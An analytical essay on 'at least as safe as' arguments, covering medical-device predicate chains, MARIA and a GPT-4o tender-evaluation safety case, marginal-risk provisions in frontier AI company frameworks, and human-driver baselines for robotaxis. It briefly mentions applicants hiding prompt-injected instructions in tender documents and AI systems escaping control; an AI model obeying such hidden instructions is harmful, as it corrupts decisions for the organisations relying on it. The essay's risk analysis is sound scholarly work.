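In the United States, a manufacturer can bring many medical devices to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

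The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an even earlier device, and cleared that device the same way. This chain of comparisons can span many generations of devices.

Safety can decline along a chain of comparisons even if each one is honest, because no test can detect a very small difference. Suppose each new device fails 5% more often than its predicate, a difference that a modest trial would easily miss. After ten generations the device fails 63% more often than the original, and after 20 it fails more than two and a half times as often. The European railway rule limits this decline by requiring a reference system that would still be approved today. American law is looser, because a device that its manufacturer has withdrawn can remain a valid predicate unless the FDA removed it from the market or a court ruled against it.

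AI-enabled devices could drift in the same way. A chain might start from a device without AI, and the task might change slightly at each step, so software for one kind of image analysis could help justify software for another.

Recalls would not reliably expose such drift, because they depend on somebody noticing a fault. If software misses slightly more tumours than its predecessor, doctors may blame each missed tumour on a difficult scan.

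### Comparing without knowing the right answer

Doctors can eventually check the outcomes of patients treated with a medical device, but many organisations want to use AI for judgements that have no known right answer, or "ground truth". *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposes a way to compare an AI system with an existing process in these cases.

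They give four reasons why ground truth may be missing. It may be unknowable. For example, nobody can find out what a defendant held in jail would have done if released. It may be delayed, as when a supplier wins a contract and its fraud surfaces years later. Establishing it may cost too much, or an organisation may prefer not to measure its own staff's mistakes.

MARIA therefore measures marginal risk, the risk that a system adds relative to a stated baseline:

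marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the baseline.

Risk here is a list of separate quantities, including safety, security, fairness, privacy and cost. Because evaluators can't measure most of these directly, they use three kinds of comparison:

- Predictability: whether a system gives the same answer when evaluators repeat, reword or reorder the input.
- Capability: how well the system does on benchmarks and on the job itself, including its speed and its agreement with human reviewers.
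- Interaction dominance: how the two systems fare against each other in games, such as trying to change each other's beliefs.

One system beats another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise evaluators must call the two incomparable. This rule is stricter than adding up the risks. It would make the old and driverless metro lines incomparable if falls and collisions were separate dimensions. But evaluators choose the dimensions, so they can omit one on which the new system does badly.

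These tests also measure harm only indirectly. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and skill at a persuasion game might make a model more dangerous. Chen and colleagues assume that greater capability, if uncontrolled, brings greater potential for harm, so a higher capability score can count both for and against a system.

Part of the method was tried on document evaluation, where two people score each application and a third steps in if the scores differ too much. A language model replaced one of the two scorers. It was consistent across ten repeated runs, but it scored at a systematically different level from the humans and generally agreed with them less than they agreed with each other. There were also signs that it might favour large vendors, and using it made the process vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an applicant hides instructions to the model in a document.

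These findings are useful warnings, but they don't establish equivalence. The trial also assumed that the human process was tolerable. It further assumed that the AI would not bring new kinds of risk that overwhelmed existing safeguards, which is something a safety assessment would normally have to establish.

### The tender-evaluation case

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on MARIA, reach a much more favourable conclusion about a similar system. Their safety case concerns a government pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who evaluate suppliers' tenders. They did not train it on past decisions, because copying those decisions would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

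Lee and colleagues compared two humans with a human and a model on 200 synthetic tenders. The two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and the human and the model 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that pairing a human with a model is no worse than the old process and that the government can safely adopt it.

The difference of 0.2 percentage points is 0.4 of one tender. If inconsistency is a simple count of tenders and the two results are independent, chance would typically shift the difference by about 1.7 points. The data would then be compatible with the new pair being inconsistent twice as often as the old one. They are evidence against a very large deterioration, but not evidence of an improvement.

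The safety case also uses its 5% threshold in two ways. In the formal argument, 5% is the largest acceptable difference between the two processes, which would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%. When reporting the result, however, the researchers compare the new pair's own rate of 2.8% with 5%, which makes the threshold a fixed limit that needs no human baseline.

A larger trial would fix the statistics, but it would still measure agreement, which is a poor guide to safety. Suppose two evaluators each wrongly pass or fail 10% of tenders, and a third person correctly settles every disagreement. If the two evaluators' mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of tenders and are both wrong on 1%, so 1% of final decisions are wrong. If they share a bias and make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, the third person never steps in, and 10% of final decisions are wrong.

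An organisation uses two evaluators partly because their disagreements expose mistakes. Replacing one of them with a model that agrees with the other evaluator more often could therefore make the process less safe. High agreement on ordinary tenders also wouldn't show what happens when a bidder attacks the model with hidden instructions, a kind of failure that the two-human process did not have.

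To measure safety, the government would need some cases with known answers. It could plant serious defects in test tenders, such as a forged certificate or an impossible price, and count how many each pair misses. It could also hide instructions in some of the tenders. Lee and colleagues report no such error rates, although their top-level claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one.

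### What equivalence needs

Equivalence works when the new system has the same function as the old one, operates in the same setting, and replaces something with a known safety record. The tender evaluator meets the first two conditions reasonably well but fails the third, because nobody knows how often the human evaluators made bad decisions.

A general-purpose model on its own lacks all three. It has no single function to compare, since the same model may draft a contract and control a web browser. Its users choose the setting. Its record is hard to establish because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover many of its abilities only after training, and a supplier may update it without the testing organisation's knowledge.

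A developer might respond by using the model's previous version as the reference system. The two systems are at least similar, and Lee and colleagues include this comparison among their templates, where an update passes if safety tests show no statistically significant decline. But this brings back the problem of drift, and small tests make it worse because they are less likely to show that a decline is significant. Developers can reduce the problem by also comparing each release with one fixed earlier version. They would still need evidence that the earlier version was safe, and one year without a disaster is weak evidence, since a system with an even chance of disaster each year would get through its first year half the time. A rival company's model could also serve as the reference system, but it may be no safer.

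Equivalence is more promising for a particular use of a model than for the model itself. French law already treats driverless shuttles and delivery vehicles this way. According to STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), the vehicle must be approved, and the operator must also demonstrate the safety of the whole service on a predefined route or zone, because each route has its own risks.

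For AI, the counterpart of a route would be a defined job, such as checking invoices in one company's accounts department with fixed access to its software. The company could compare the model's errors with those of the existing process, if it had recorded the latter. If it then let the model make payments as well, it would need a new comparison. When a driverless service has no comparable predecessor, French law allows the operator to carry out a specific safety study instead.

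## No more dangerous than what is already available

Frontier developers often apply a form of equivalence to a whole model by asking how much danger it would add to what people can already do. This added danger is the model's marginal risk.

This differs from GAMAB because a new AI model usually joins the models that people already use, whereas a new metro line replaces the old one. If the new line is as safe as the old one, passengers are no worse off. But two equally dangerous AI models would each pass a comparison with the other, and together they might pose twice the risk of either.

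### Four baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates "pre-AI" baselines, which leave out modern AI systems, from "post-AI" baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. A pre-AI baseline is usually the technology available in a fixed year. The main post-AI baselines are the developer's previous model, a competitor's model, and openly downloadable models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify.

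Suppose a new model gives a novice a 13% chance of completing a difficult step towards a biological weapon. With these invented figures for the alternatives, the same model adds anything from 1 to 11 percentage points:

| Baseline | Novice's chance without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Technology of 2023 | 2% | 11 points |
| Best openly downloadable model | 9% | 4 points |
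| Developer's previous model | 10% | 3 points |
| Competitor's model | 12% | 1 point |

A company that allowed an increase of at most 5 points would have to add safeguards if it used the 2023 baseline, but not if it used any of the others.

"Pre-AI" is a loose name, because the reference point can include some AI models. For help with novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with the best AI models of 2023 as its reference point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, for known biological and chemical threats.

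A fixed reference year makes results comparable over time, but it becomes less realistic as time passes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, points out that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023, a developer who compares today's attacker with one from 2023 may blame the model for danger that came from cheaper equipment.

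Some risks have no pre-AI baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the historical frequency of events such as cyberattacks to estimate the risk without language models, then estimates how much the models add. This method is harder to apply to loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, because there is no history of it happening without AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends marginal risk mainly for dangers that AI makes worse, and total risk for dangers that AI creates.

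### The case for marginal risk

The best argument for marginal risk is that it measures what a decision changes. Suppose anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with a cyberattack. A company runs an equally capable model on its own servers and blocks such requests, along with many harmless ones from people who defend computer networks. If attackers can easily switch to the downloadable model, the block protects nobody and the defenders lose a useful tool. An absolute limit might still require the block, while a marginal comparison would let the company drop it and spend the money on a safeguard that works.

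Marginal risk is also easier to measure. A researcher can give one group of volunteers a model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless version of a dangerous task. The researcher doesn't need to know how many people would attempt the real thing. In the earlier example of an attack, each person's chance of success rose tenfold, whether ten people tried or a hundred.

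But a ratio like this is not enough to decide whether the increase is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that the same percentage increase means far more deaths when the cause of death is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. To turn "tenfold" into expected deaths, somebody has to estimate the number of attackers and the damage they would do, which is most of the work of estimating absolute risk. Using marginal risk avoids that work only when the increase is close to zero.

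Developers also argue that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If a careful company stops while others continue, it could lose customers, influence over regulation and the ability to study the most capable models, without preventing any of the dangers that led it to stop.

### What companies have written

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

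| Company and version | Provision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
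| Meta, February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including openly downloadable models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools |

These provisions differ a lot in strength. Amazon's example of an existing tool is internet search, and its wording may not cover rival models. Google DeepMind went further in February 2025, when it wrote that whether it adopted the whole framework might depend on what other organisations did. It removed that line in September.

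OpenAI attached the most conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised that before adjusting its requirements it would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and assess that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition prevents OpenAI's safeguards from being the worst, but it would allow them to weaken a lot. If the other developer blocked 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to blocking 51% and still meet the condition. Preventing such a large drop therefore depends almost entirely on the condition about overall risk. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

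Meta's definition has a logical gap. If two companies each release a model that is sufficient for an attack, the attack could still occur if either model were removed, so neither is critical under the definition. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

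### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic made the clearest move from absolute to marginal risk. In 2023 it became the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment to "keep risks below acceptable levels", and that commitment did not mention competitors.

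However, the 2023 version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, and only after consulting the government. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to the one in the table above. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the wider exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, but that many people believed the promise to pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

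Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in Version 3, released on February 24, 2026. It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately do worse than they would by acting together. It argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

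The policy now lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain its existing ASL-3 safeguards and expects to meet its own recommendation. The gap between plan and recommendation is much wider for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such AI would not make even users backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require enough security to stop those states from stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep full logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish reports. It says that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

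The policy still requires Anthropic to report absolute risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the risk left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The company must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and proceeds partly because its own contribution is small, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that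 helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

Anthropic also promises to be more cautious in some cases, depending on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no promise to delay if some competitors are careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The old policy began with strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if others fell short. Williams and Freund observe that the new one begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead.

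Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. In April it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, keeps the basic structure, and none of the amendments restored the promise to pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to see it more positively. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive requirements. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reporting.

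The new policy should make Anthropic's reports more candid about absolute risk, because the company can now admit that this risk is high without having to stop. It still has an incentive to conclude that its own contribution is small. The board and the trust can resist that conclusion, but they start from a report that the company's own staff wrote.

### What a company must know about its competitor

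A company may want to weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues break this decision into three steps and say that no framework explains how a company would carry them out.

1. Establish that the competitor's model has crossed the capability threshold. This is difficult even for a company's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A company knows far less about a competitor's model, and the competitor's publicity may exaggerate what it can do.
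2. Establish that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Competitors keep some of their safeguards secret, and others are hard to see from outside, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different methods.
3. Establish that weakening the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The company needs a definition of "meaningfully" and a way to predict the effect of removing each safeguard.

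If a company got each of the three steps right 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right about half the time. But the errors may not be independent, because a company that wants to save money has the same motive to overrate its competitor's model, underrate its competitor's safeguards and underestimate the effect of weakening its own.

The first two steps are much easier when the other model is openly downloadable. The company can test it directly and check how easily an attacker could remove its safeguards. Its developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded, whereas a competitor that hosts its own model could fix it the next day. An openly downloadable model is therefore the most defensible competitor to compare against, although the third step remains.

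### When a second dangerous model adds risk

For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues give three conditions for the total risk to stay the same: attackers know about the other dangerous model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

The risk added by removing a model's safeguards depends on how many attackers already know about an unguarded alternative. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, and an unguarded model raises each one's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Sixty of them know about a competitor's unguarded model and use it. The other 40 use only a popular chatbot whose safeguards stop them from getting help. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.064 a year. If the chatbot's developer removes its safeguards because "attackers can already get this elsewhere",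 the number rises to 0.1, an increase of more than half.

The third condition fails when models have different strengths. One might be good at planning an attack and another at writing the code, so an attacker with access to both could succeed even if neither would be enough alone.

Accidents don't require an attacker, and they usually increase with the number of users. Suppose two chatbots each hold 10 million conversations about health a year. One gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000 and the other in one out of a million, for a total of 110 dangerous answers a year. If the safer chatbot's company lowers its standard to match its competitor, the total rises to 200. The people who receive the extra 90 answers would not otherwise have received them from the competitor.

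The argument is even weaker for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second with the same independent chance raises the risk of at least one escape to almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might interact, for instance by exchanging code.

This also answers critics' common objection that nobody would excuse a biology laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic because another laboratory was equally careless. Nobody should, but a correct marginal calculation wouldn't excuse it either, because the second laboratory nearly doubles the risk. The argument from availability works only when one danger replaces another. Developers who use it for accidents or loss of control are miscalculating the added risk, as well as making a questionable moral claim.

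### How small increases add up

Even a company that measures marginal risk perfectly can contribute to a dangerous total. If ten releases are each 5% riskier than the one before, the tenth is 63% riskier than the fixed baseline, just as in the chain of medical devices. A company that allowed at most a 10% increase over the fixed baseline would have to stop or add safeguards at the second release, which is 10.25% riskier.

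With AI, this drift can be faster and more deliberate. Device makers may miss the small differences, but AI developers could detect every increase and accept each one because it is small. Developers can also use each other's releases as reference points. If five developers each release two models a year, and each compares its model with the riskiest one on the market, the industry can take all ten steps in a single year.

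A percentage limit also allows larger increases as the risk grows. If the original risk is one in 1,000 a year, the first 5% increase adds 0.05 in 1,000, and the tenth adds about 0.08 in 1,000. An absolute limit fixes this, but a company could still divide one large increase among several releases. Any workable limit has to cap the total increase from all developers over a period of time. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk a month, the total rises by about ten points a month while each company reports an increase of one.

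*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the total risk from AI grow exponentially. It particularly objects to justifying the release of one openly downloadable model by comparing it with the previous one, since each such release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

Standards can also collapse suddenly. If every company may match the least careful one, a single reckless release could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards at about the same time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a worse version, in which companies treat models they expect competitors to release as already available. Each could then behave recklessly because it predicts that the others will.

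A fixed baseline prevents this drift, but the Frontier Model Forum worries that developers couldn't keep to one if less careful competitors ignored it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Reporting comparisons with both kinds of baseline would be better, because a widening gap between the results would reveal the drift.

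### Three developers and one catastrophe

Critics also argue that because only about three to ten companies build frontier models, one company's share of the total risk should be at least a tenth. If the total is a 30% chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still 3%, which no regulator would accept from any other industry.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that risks don't always divide so evenly. For example, three developers might each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making that system safe. The first developer to build one determines the outcome, because a safe system would prevent later dangerous ones. The chance that at least one developer builds such a system is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and the chance of catastrophe is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With only two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%,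 so the third adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

The calculation is correct, and it shows that a company's marginal risk can be small in a terrible situation. This depends on the existing risk being very high. If each developer instead had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 1.99% with two developers and 2.97% with three, so the third would add almost its full 1%.

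It also shows why marginal risk is a poor guide for the industry as a whole. Each of the three developers can treat the other two as given and calculate that it adds 2.88 percentage points of risk. Those contributions total 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the 89.28% chance of catastrophe. No developer's marginal analysis accounts for the rest, even though the three would remove the entire risk if they could agree to stop.

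The example leaves out how developers affect each other. If a third competitor made everyone hurry, and each developer's chance of making its system safe fell from 10% to 5%, the total would reach 94.2%. The newcomer would then have added almost 8 points instead of 3.

A more careful newcomer could lower the total risk, which is roughly what Anthropic hopes to do. If the third developer had a 50% chance of making its system safe, and every developer that succeeded in building a system was equally likely to be first, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 86.4% to about 76%. But the newcomer would need about a 19% chance of making its system safe, nearly twice that of each of the others, just to keep the risk from rising. A company that joins the race for this reason has to be right about how much safer it is, and it has a motive to overestimate.

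The most important assumption in the argument is that competitors' risks are fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". "Unavoidably" is accurate for a model that people have already downloaded, but applying it to a model that a competitor plans to train next year is a prediction about what companies and governments will do. One company's decision to continue can help make that prediction come true.

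A developer can slow down on its own, at least briefly. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards. Neither step was conditional on what competitors did. A short pause doesn't prove that a company could sustain a long one, but OpenAI had a good reason not to wait for others. It was worried partly about what its own models might do during training, and a competitor's carelessness would not have reduced that danger.

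## At least as safe as a human: the case of self-driving cars

An AI system can be as safe as another and still be dangerous. Comparing it with people avoids this problem but requires knowing how safe people are. Few jobs have safety records as good as those for driving, where police and insurers have counted crashes for decades. Several governments have now written a human baseline into their rules for self-driving cars, and one company's cars have driven far enough without human drivers for it to compare their safety with that baseline.

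### From a "positive balance of risks" to a careful driver

In 2016 the German transport ministry appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives, led by a former constitutional judge, to write ethical rules for automated driving. Rule 2 of the Ethics Commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), allows a state to license automated systems only if they promise less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Under Rule 3, unavoidable remaining risks are no obstacle if the balance is positive.

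Engineers now call this test positive risk balance. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) reports that work on an international standard, ISO 5083, adopted the commission's test as a requirement that automated systems statistically outperform human drivers. The commission had not specified which human drivers to use for comparison, how large the improvement should be, or how certain it had to be.

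British law specifies the kind of human driver that automated vehicles are compared with. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles meant to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles, which is close to the German test.

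Under the Department for Transport's draft principles, published in *Automated vehicles* (2026), vehicles should match such drivers but need not beat them. The department did not ask for more because nobody had defined a higher standard and extra requirements would delay the vehicles and their benefits. The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

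Other countries have chosen nearly the same human driver as their reference point. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved rules requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The resulting UN regulation is not yet in force, because countries that are party to the underlying agreement have six months from July 30 to object, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). It should take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

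China published a mandatory standard in August 2026 that applies from July 1, 2027. It requires cars that drive themselves under set conditions, including those that may ask a human to take over, to be at least as safe as a "qualified and attentive human driver", as The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles* translates the phrase. According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), authorities will assess each manufacturer's safety management and documents, and outside testers will then check the system on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

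### Which human?

Before the British Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, asked the public about three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed.

The average driver is the easiest of the three to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose such drivers cover 5% of the miles in a city and have 40% of its serious crashes. Of every 100 serious crashes, careful drivers then have 60 while covering 95% of the miles, which is equivalent to about 63 over the full distance. An automated system that had 80 over the same distance would have 20% fewer serious crashes than the average driver but 27% more than a careful one.

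Using an ideal driver as the reference point would set a far stricter standard. In 2020, human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain. If an ideal driver avoided all of those, the limit in the same example would fall from 100 crashes to 12. That limit is probably too strict, since even an ideal driver cannot avoid every crash that somebody else causes.

The 5% and 40% are invented, and nobody has good local figures to replace them. Police record whether a driver who crashed was drunk, but not how many miles drunk drivers cover without crashing. The robotaxi company Waymo gives this as a reason for comparing its cars with all local drivers. In simulations, it also compares them with a stricter model, an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger.

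Even a small change of comparison group can matter. An insurance study found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, but 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The drivers of these newer cars therefore had about a fifth fewer claims than human drivers overall.

The human crash rate depends heavily on location. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the kinds of streets it uses in Phoenix, and 6.71 in San Francisco. A self-driving system with 3 per million miles would have less than half the human rate in San Francisco but 54% more than the human rate in Phoenix. A regulator who compared San Francisco's robotaxis with the national average would judge them too harshly, because human drivers there have far more injury crashes per mile than drivers nationwide.

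The laws allow different ways of describing the careful driver, including a mathematical model. An earlier UN regulation, for cars that keep themselves in lane, contains a Japanese model of a competent and careful driver that separates crashes such a driver could have prevented from those nobody could. Which crashes count as preventable depends on the assumed reaction time. At 30 miles an hour, a driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react travels 10 metres before braking, and one who takes 1.5 seconds travels 20. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the driver who reacts more slowly is certain to hit them, but the other has a chance to slow down.

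Another way is to list behaviours. The British draft has ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering using the standard of driving required to enter training as a driving examiner. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed UN guidance in May 2026 under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, using either method. Manufacturers would therefore keep some control over how the driver they have to match is defined.

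The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than humans. It rejected this because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets the target, local crash records are unreliable, and crash statistics become available only after the vehicles are on the road. It believes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible but unproven. An examiner who sees a person drive well for 40 minutes can assume that the person will also recognise a child in a Halloween costume, but the same assumption about a machine needs its own evidence.

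### How many miles a comparison needs

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars must drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). To have 95% confidence that the fleet is no deadlier than humans, a tester needs a distance that a fleet exactly as deadly as humans would complete without a death only 5% of the time:

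e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3.0 ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Kalra and Paddock used a slightly different formula and also got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

Even a very safe fleet could fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing the distance without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

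Proving a modest improvement takes many more miles. RAND estimates 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths and a fleet 20% safer would cause about 43.6. Chance typically shifts a count of 43.6 by its square root, 6.6. The gap of 10.9 deaths is about 1.65 times that, just enough for 95% confidence.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that this kind of estimate is inaccurate when there are few crashes, because it relies on the bell curve. The paper proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. Its objection is minor for an estimate based on 44 deaths but serious for one based on three.

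Comparing automated cars with human drivers takes far less driving for injuries than for deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common. At RAND's rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, a fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Nearly all the useful evidence about automated cars therefore concerns injuries.

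The calculation also assumes that every mile tests the same system in the same conditions. If a software update changes how the cars brake, the earlier miles tested a different system. Miles driven in sunny Phoenix also provide little evidence of how safely the cars drive in snow. In an exchange quoted in Ladkin's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Phil Koopman, an American specialist in automated vehicle safety, called the RAND paper dated and said that later work had found many limits to such calculations. Ladkin complained that the paper ignored aerospace researchers who had studied the problem more than two decades earlier.

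### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares the number of crashes they were in, whoever was at fault, with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

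| Crashes involving | Expected from humans | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even with only three serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, it is about 79% to 85%. Both intervals are calculated as if the human figures were exact, so they don't cover mistakes in the comparison itself.

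Waymo takes those figures from police reports and official mileage in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate by nearly half, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two rows of the table for unreported crashes, so they probably understate its advantage a little, because it has to report its own crashes.

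Under any reasonable change to these assumptions, Waymo's cars still have far fewer injury crashes than local drivers. In September 2026 Waymo went further in its publicity, announcing that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. But 841 is a best estimate rather than a minimum, and it would be about 510 without the adjustment for unreported crashes.

Results for individual cities can also mislead. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

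The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and data from about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. It counts only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own.

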